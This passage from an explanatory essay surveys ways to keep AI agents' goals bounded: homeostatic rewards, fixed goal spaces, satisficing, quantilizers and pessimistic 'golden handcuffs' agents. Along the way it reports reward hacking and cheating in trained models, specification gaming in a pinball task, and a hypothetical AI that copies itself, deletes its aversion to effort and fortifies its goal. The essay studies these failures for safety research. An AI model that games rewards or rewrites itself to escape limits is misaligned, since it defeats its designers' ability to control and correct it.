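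Such episodes change the learned goal directly, but only if they are common enough for training to correct the habit. In CoinRun, changing 2% of the levels corrected much of the problem. A regret-based curriculum would repeat the episodes in which the ant wanders, so they could be rarer at first.

The choice between a near and a far point helps keep the learned goals bounded only if the ant fails more often at the far one. If it reaches both equally often, always picking the far point doesn't lower its reward, so training on that reward won't correct the habit.

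Example answers can cover such ties because a model that learns by imitation doesn't need a difference in reward. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) studies how to teach language models moderate caution with money. In *tie-training*, one of the methods it compares, the model learns from 1,000 questions with worked answers, and in 300 of the questions two or three options are exactly tied for best.

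Models didn't always apply the lesson when the format changed. When Dhoot and colleagues removed the menu of options and asked models to divide a budget freely, models with this training often answered in the template they had learned and staked the whole budget on the gamble. So did models trained on worked answers without ties. These models failed to be cautious rather than failing to stop, but a habit of stopping could depend just as much on format. The cheating models in *Countdown-Code* dropped a nearly universal habit when one passage was removed from the prompt.

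A designer would therefore want to vary the signals that tell the agent a goal is met, and to test it on some signals that it didn't see in training. An agent that stops only when it sees a particular signal, such as a green tick, has learned little about when it has enough.

### Fix the goal space

A fixed goal space limits the tasks that a curriculum generator can produce. This works up to a point, as in the point maze of Florensa and colleagues, where the generator eventually had almost no harder tasks left to set.

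The limit applies to the generator, though, not to the trained policy, which gives an output for any input. If someone enters a target 100 metres away, the ant's network still sends commands to the joints, but training has shaped its response only inside the square. Many rules produce the same behaviour there, including "walk to *g*" and "walk towards *g* and keep going", and the fixed goal space doesn't favour one over the other. In CoinRun, a wall closed off the levels, and the agent kept running once the wall became permeable.

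Preferences can also extend past the range in which a model learned them. Dhoot and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models learned caution from low-stakes choices and partly kept it when the stakes were astronomically larger. The researchers wanted that preference to carry over, but an unwanted one could too. An agent that learned to prefer the higher number on tasks labelled from 1 to 10 might keep preferring higher numbers above 10, because nothing in its training would have taught it to stop there.

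Designers can limit goals more firmly by enforcing the goal space during use. The software that passes targets to the ant can reject any point outside the square, and because the ant cannot set its own target, this check is enough to keep its targets inside. This is harder with a language model because its goals are text, with no coordinates for a filter to check, and it can write further goals for itself.

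### Use rewards that can be satisfied

All the rewards so far pay for success. A *homeostatic reward* pays for bringing something closer to the right level, as an animal does with its temperature or blood sugar. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, start from a set of internal variables *h*ᵢ, each with a set-point *h*ᵢ\*. The *drive* D measures how far the variables are from their set-points:

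D(H) = (Σᵢ |*h*ᵢ\* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/m)

The numbers *n* and *m* set the shape of the curve. The reward for an action is the fall in drive that it brings about:

r = D(before) − D(after)

With one variable and *n* = *m* = 1, the drive is the distance from the set-point. Suppose the set-point is 10. Adding two units at 6 reduces the distance from 4 to 2 and gives a reward of 2. Adding the same two units at 10 increases the distance from 0 to 2 and gives a reward of −2, so the agent does better to avoid it.

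The agent must also prefer reward now to reward later. Without discounting, an agent at 10 could drift to 14 and come back, losing 4 and then regaining 4, with no net loss. If each step of delay multiplies reward by 0.9, the return trip is worth only 3.6, so the agent loses 0.4 overall. Keramati and Gutkin prove that with discounting, the policy that collects the most reward also minimises the discounted sum of deviations from the set-point.

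The simulated agents did stop seeking more. A thirsty agent learned to press a key for water, pressed it faster for a while, and then slowed down as it approached its set-point. It took the same total amount whether all the water came by mouth or half of it went straight to the stomach. In another simulation, 100,000 agents started 30 units from the set-point and could move up or down one unit at a time. On average they converged on the set-point, and none strayed more than 61 units from it over 1,500 steps. All these agents took their internal state as an input. Without that input, a policy couldn't respond differently to thirst and satisfaction.

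A faulty sensor can remove the limit. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, the agent calculates its reward from how filling something tastes, because digestion takes time. They use this to explain why animals work for saccharin, which tastes nourishing but has no calories. Suppose the agent is at 6 and each sip tastes like 2 units but delivers none. Every sip earns 2 and leaves the agent at 6, so a hundred sips earn 200. The same could happen to a robot rewarded for filling a tank if its gauge were stuck.

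Satiation also disappears if the set-point rises with each success. If the designer adds 2 to the set-point whenever the agent reaches it, then when the agent reaches 10, the set-point becomes 12. Moving from 10 to 12 now brings a reward of 2 instead of a penalty of 2. At 12 the set-point becomes 14, and the agent can earn another 2. Each step looks homeostatic, but the total reward grows without limit as the agent keeps climbing. A designer who combines homeostatic rewards with an escalating curriculum has to make sure that the curriculum doesn't move the set-points.

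This assumes that the program doesn't count the raised set-point as a new increase in drive. If it does, the agent loses 2 in reward one step after each success. An agent that looked ahead would then get more reward by stopping just short of the set-point, for much the same reason that the Chilean salespeople slowed down.

### A capped reward that broke the learning

Metoyer tested what happens when an agent can satisfy its needs directly. In the main task, the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square, and it earned a reward of 1 − 0.9·(*t*/640) for reaching the square at step *t*. It also had needs to see new views, pick up objects and open doors, which all grew a little at every step. Reducing these needs earned extra reward, intended to help the agent learn the task. In some runs, the agent had an action that set all its needs to zero.

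The extra reward has a strict cap. Because each step pays the drive before minus the drive after, the intermediate terms cancel:

total = (D₀ − D₁) + (D₁ − D₂) + … + (D_{T−1} − D_T) = D₀ − D_T

The drive is never negative, so the total can't exceed the starting drive, D₀ = 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. Metoyer proves that this cap also holds with discounting and however the agent uses the reset action. Solving the task can earn more than the cap, as at least one way of reaching the goal did in each of 200 layouts checked after the experiments.

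With the reset action, agents learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it. The failing agents' choices stayed close to random. The best possible policy would have used the reset once or twice and then gone to the goal, so giving up didn't maximize reward. The learning algorithm failed to find the better policy. With a penalty of 0.1 per reset, agents learned the task in every run, but with a penalty of 0.01 they learned it in only 3 of 20.

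This is a warning about usefulness more than escalation, because the failing agents didn't aim for anything larger. Another of Metoyer's results bears on satiation, because a capped reward produced a loop with no natural end. When needs grew quickly, some agents kept dropping the key and picking it up again, which relieved one need while the other two rose to their maximum. This behaviour earned an average of −0.94 per episode, and no agent of this kind ever outscored the best solution of the task.

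*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) found a similar result in simple text-based grid worlds. Reinforcement learning did not correct the agents' pursuit of a faulty reward, and the paper suggests that better exploration alone may not be enough.

### Many needs instead of one

Roland Pihlakas, one of the researchers behind *BioBlue*, argues that AI systems should have many homeostatic objectives at once. In the simplest version, the reward is

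R = −Σᵢ wᵢ·(targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

where wᵢ is the weight of each objective. Squaring makes one large deviation worse than several small ones. With weights of 1, two variables that are each 3 units off cost 18, while one that is 6 units off costs 36. An agent therefore does best by attending to whichever objective is furthest from its target. When everything is near its target, there is little left to gain, and Pihlakas expects the agent to rest, to have less reason for extreme measures and to put up less resistance to being switched off.

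Some objectives, such as money, have no natural target. For these, Pihlakas proposes concave rewards, which grow more slowly the more the agent has. If the reward is the natural logarithm of the amount, going from 10 to 20 adds 0.69 and going from 100 to 110 adds 0.10. An agent with several such objectives would spread its effort among them, but would never have a reason to stop altogether.

Pihlakas acknowledges that the targets can be wrong. An agent with an unreachable target may do damage trying to reach it, and an outsider could manipulate an agent by pushing one of its variables away from its target. In tests so far, the language models in *BioBlue* overshot with two variables even though this lowered their reward, and Pihlakas reports that standard reinforcement-learning algorithms were also a poor fit for his homeostatic benchmarks. These results suggest that a well-designed reward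 is not enough to make a learner behave homeostatically, though they don't refute the argument about incentives.

One critic objects that limiting an AI's goal doesn't limit the effort that could go into securing it, even if the AI dislikes effort. An AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and finds all effort slightly unpleasant would not bother to build a fortress around the bin. But it could easily copy itself, delete the part of the copy that dislikes effort, and let the copy guard the paperclips. The critic argues that having several needs wouldn't help, because the AI could attend to its other needs while its copy builds the fortress.

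The squared penalty makes this worse. Losing all 100 paperclips would carry a penalty of 100² = 10,000, so even a 0.01% risk that they are all stolen has an expected penalty of 1, the same as the penalty for one paperclip that is certainly missing. An agent with this reward has as much reason to remove that risk as to replace the missing paperclip.

Pihlakas replies that an agent should be responsible for what its copies do, that guarding should have diminishing returns, and that a fortress would probably harm some of the agent's other objectives. He also says that homeostasis is necessary but not sufficient for safety. These requirements are sensible, but they are additions to the set-points. A designer would also have to penalize resource use and side effects, including those of the agent's copies.

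### Train the bounded preference itself

Since a bounded reward can leave a policy with an unbounded goal, developers might try to instil a bounded preference directly. This was the main aim of Dhoot and colleagues. They wanted models that value resources according to

u(*x*) = −e^(−0.01*x*)

where *x* is an amount in dollars. This value starts at −1 for nothing and approaches 0 without ever reaching it, so the first $1,000 brings in more than 99.99% of all the value there is to gain. A model with this preference should take a certain $40 over an even chance of $100, which is worth only about $38 to it. It should also take a 75% chance of $600 over a certain $5, because the aim is moderation and not timidity.

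They wrote the preference down as a description of the model's character. One copy of the model, the teacher, had this description in its prompt. Another copy answered 960 open-ended questions about decisions under uncertainty and learned to match what the teacher would have written. None of the questions used the test's format, a menu of options with explicit probabilities.

Two Qwen models carried the preference over to new formats well. The best versions made the intended choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked answers in the test format. For two Gemma models, the conventional methods did as well or better. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious. In a separate test with gambles where both options should seem almost equally good, it erred on the side of caution every time. All four models also became more inclined towards immediate rewards,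 which was unintended.

These are written answers about imaginary money, and they concern wealth rather than difficulty. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) could also give a model a chosen attitude to risk by fine-tuning it. But the preferences they measured across twelve models changed with the wording of the prompt, so a model that seems satisfied with what it has in one conversation may not be in another.

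### Limit the effort as well as the target

An agent that builds a fortress around its paperclips is putting too much effort into its goal. One remedy is to build an agent that looks for a good enough option instead of the best one, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. *Neural Risk-sensitive Satisficing in Contextual Bandits* (2025) builds on a learning rule of this kind, which stops exploring as soon as it finds an action above its aspiration level, the reward that counts as good enough. According to *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026), which analyses the same rule, exploration doesn't settle if this level is too high to attain. If the level rose after every success, it would eventually become too high, and the agent would keep exploring.

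Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, argues that an agent able to change its own program might not remain a satisficer. His satisficer only needs its expected utility to reach a set level. If that level is 9 paperclips, for example, it can stop when it is 90% sure of having made 10. A maximiser's expected utility is always at least as high, so the agent can reach its level by turning itself into a maximiser. This may also be the easiest way if the alternative is a complicated plan.

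A reader of the essay supplied an example in which the agent has to do it. Sally needs an expected 9 paperclips and enters a game show that begins with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she declines, 10. As a satisficer she would accept the 9, so her expected total before the toss is

½·8 + ½·9 = 8.5

which is below her level. As a maximiser she would wait for the 10, and her expected total would be ½·8 + ½·10 = 9. Rewriting herself as a maximiser gets her to 9, and staying as she is doesn't.

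Other readers replied that this depends on what the limit applies to. For Armstrong's agent, it applies to the expected number of paperclips. If it instead applies to each outcome, so that 10 paperclips are worth no more than 9, Sally's expected value is 8.5 whether or not she rewrites herself, so she gains nothing by doing it. Armstrong accepts this but calls such an agent a maximiser with a bounded utility function. He expects it to count its paperclips obsessively to make sure that it has them, which is the same problem as the fortress.

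Satisficing also leaves open what the agent will do, because every action that reaches the target level is equally acceptable. The agent could make nine paperclips by hand or build a machine that makes them without end. This doesn't establish that trained systems would behave this way. The forum user jemal young objects that there is no empirical support so far for the idea that agents become maximisers to reduce uncertainty, and points out that models trained to be helpful stop without trouble.

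*Quantilizers*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in work for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), choose among acceptable actions in a defined way. The designer starts with a base distribution, such as the actions that people would take and how often they would take them. A *q*-quantilizer ranks these actions by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction *q*. With *q* = 0.1, it draws from the top 10%. Its chance of choosing any action *a* then has an upper limit:

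P(quantilizer chooses *a*) ≤ P(base chooses *a*) / *q*

If people would choose some disastrous plan once in 10,000 times, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it at most once in 1,000 times, even if the plan has the highest score, in which case a maximiser would choose it every time. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that, by the same reasoning, the expected harm from a 0.1-quantilizer is at most ten times the expected harm from the base distribution. This also answers much of Armstrong's argument. Building a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, but people rarely do it, so a quantilizer rarely does it either.

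Carey (2019) tested the idea in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, using three simulated tasks where the score was a flawed measure of what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, an agent can keep scoring forever by trapping the ball between two bumpers and nudging the table. Carey trained quantilizers on the best-scoring human demonstrations and compared them with an imitator of all the demonstrations and with an agent trained to maximise the score.

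The maximising agents got high scores in all three tasks but did poorly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation in only one task, in which a one-legged robot hops forward, and only with *q* = 0.01. They did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. This mixed result fits a condition given in *When to use quantilization*, which says that quantilizing is worthwhile when some fairly common actions are much better than average, and that imitation is best otherwise.

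The protection also weakens when an agent quantilizes one step at a time. With *q* = 0.1, each step can be ten times as likely as in the base distribution, so a particular two-step sequence can be a hundred times as likely, and a three-step sequence a thousand times. Choosing a whole policy at once avoids this but is harder. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

Whether quantilizing prevents an escalating drive depends mostly on the base distribution. People raise their targets after success, and a model that imitates them may do so too. Suppose 5% of the demonstrations go past the target, and these get the highest scores. A 0.1-quantilizer samples from the top-scoring 10%, so it would go past the target half the time. If the base distribution comes from a policy that already has an escalating drive, quantilizing won't remove it.

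*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) proposes another way to hold an agent back. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also believes a very bad reward, −L, is possible. An agent that has reliably earned high rewards then has a lot to lose by trying something new. Suppose it earns 0.9 by familiar means and thinks a new scheme would earn 1 with 99% probability and −100 otherwise. The scheme's expected reward is 0.99 − 1 = −0.01, so the agent doesn't try it. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted reward falls below a threshold.

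Ebtekar and Cohen prove that such an agent eventually does nearly as well as its best mentor, and that its own choices won't be the first to cause any event in a broad class of simply describable events. Their proofs are for an idealised agent, and they have not trained one. The method also restrains an agent only from what is new to it, and an agent from a long escalating curriculum has moved on to a slightly harder task many times and usually done well.
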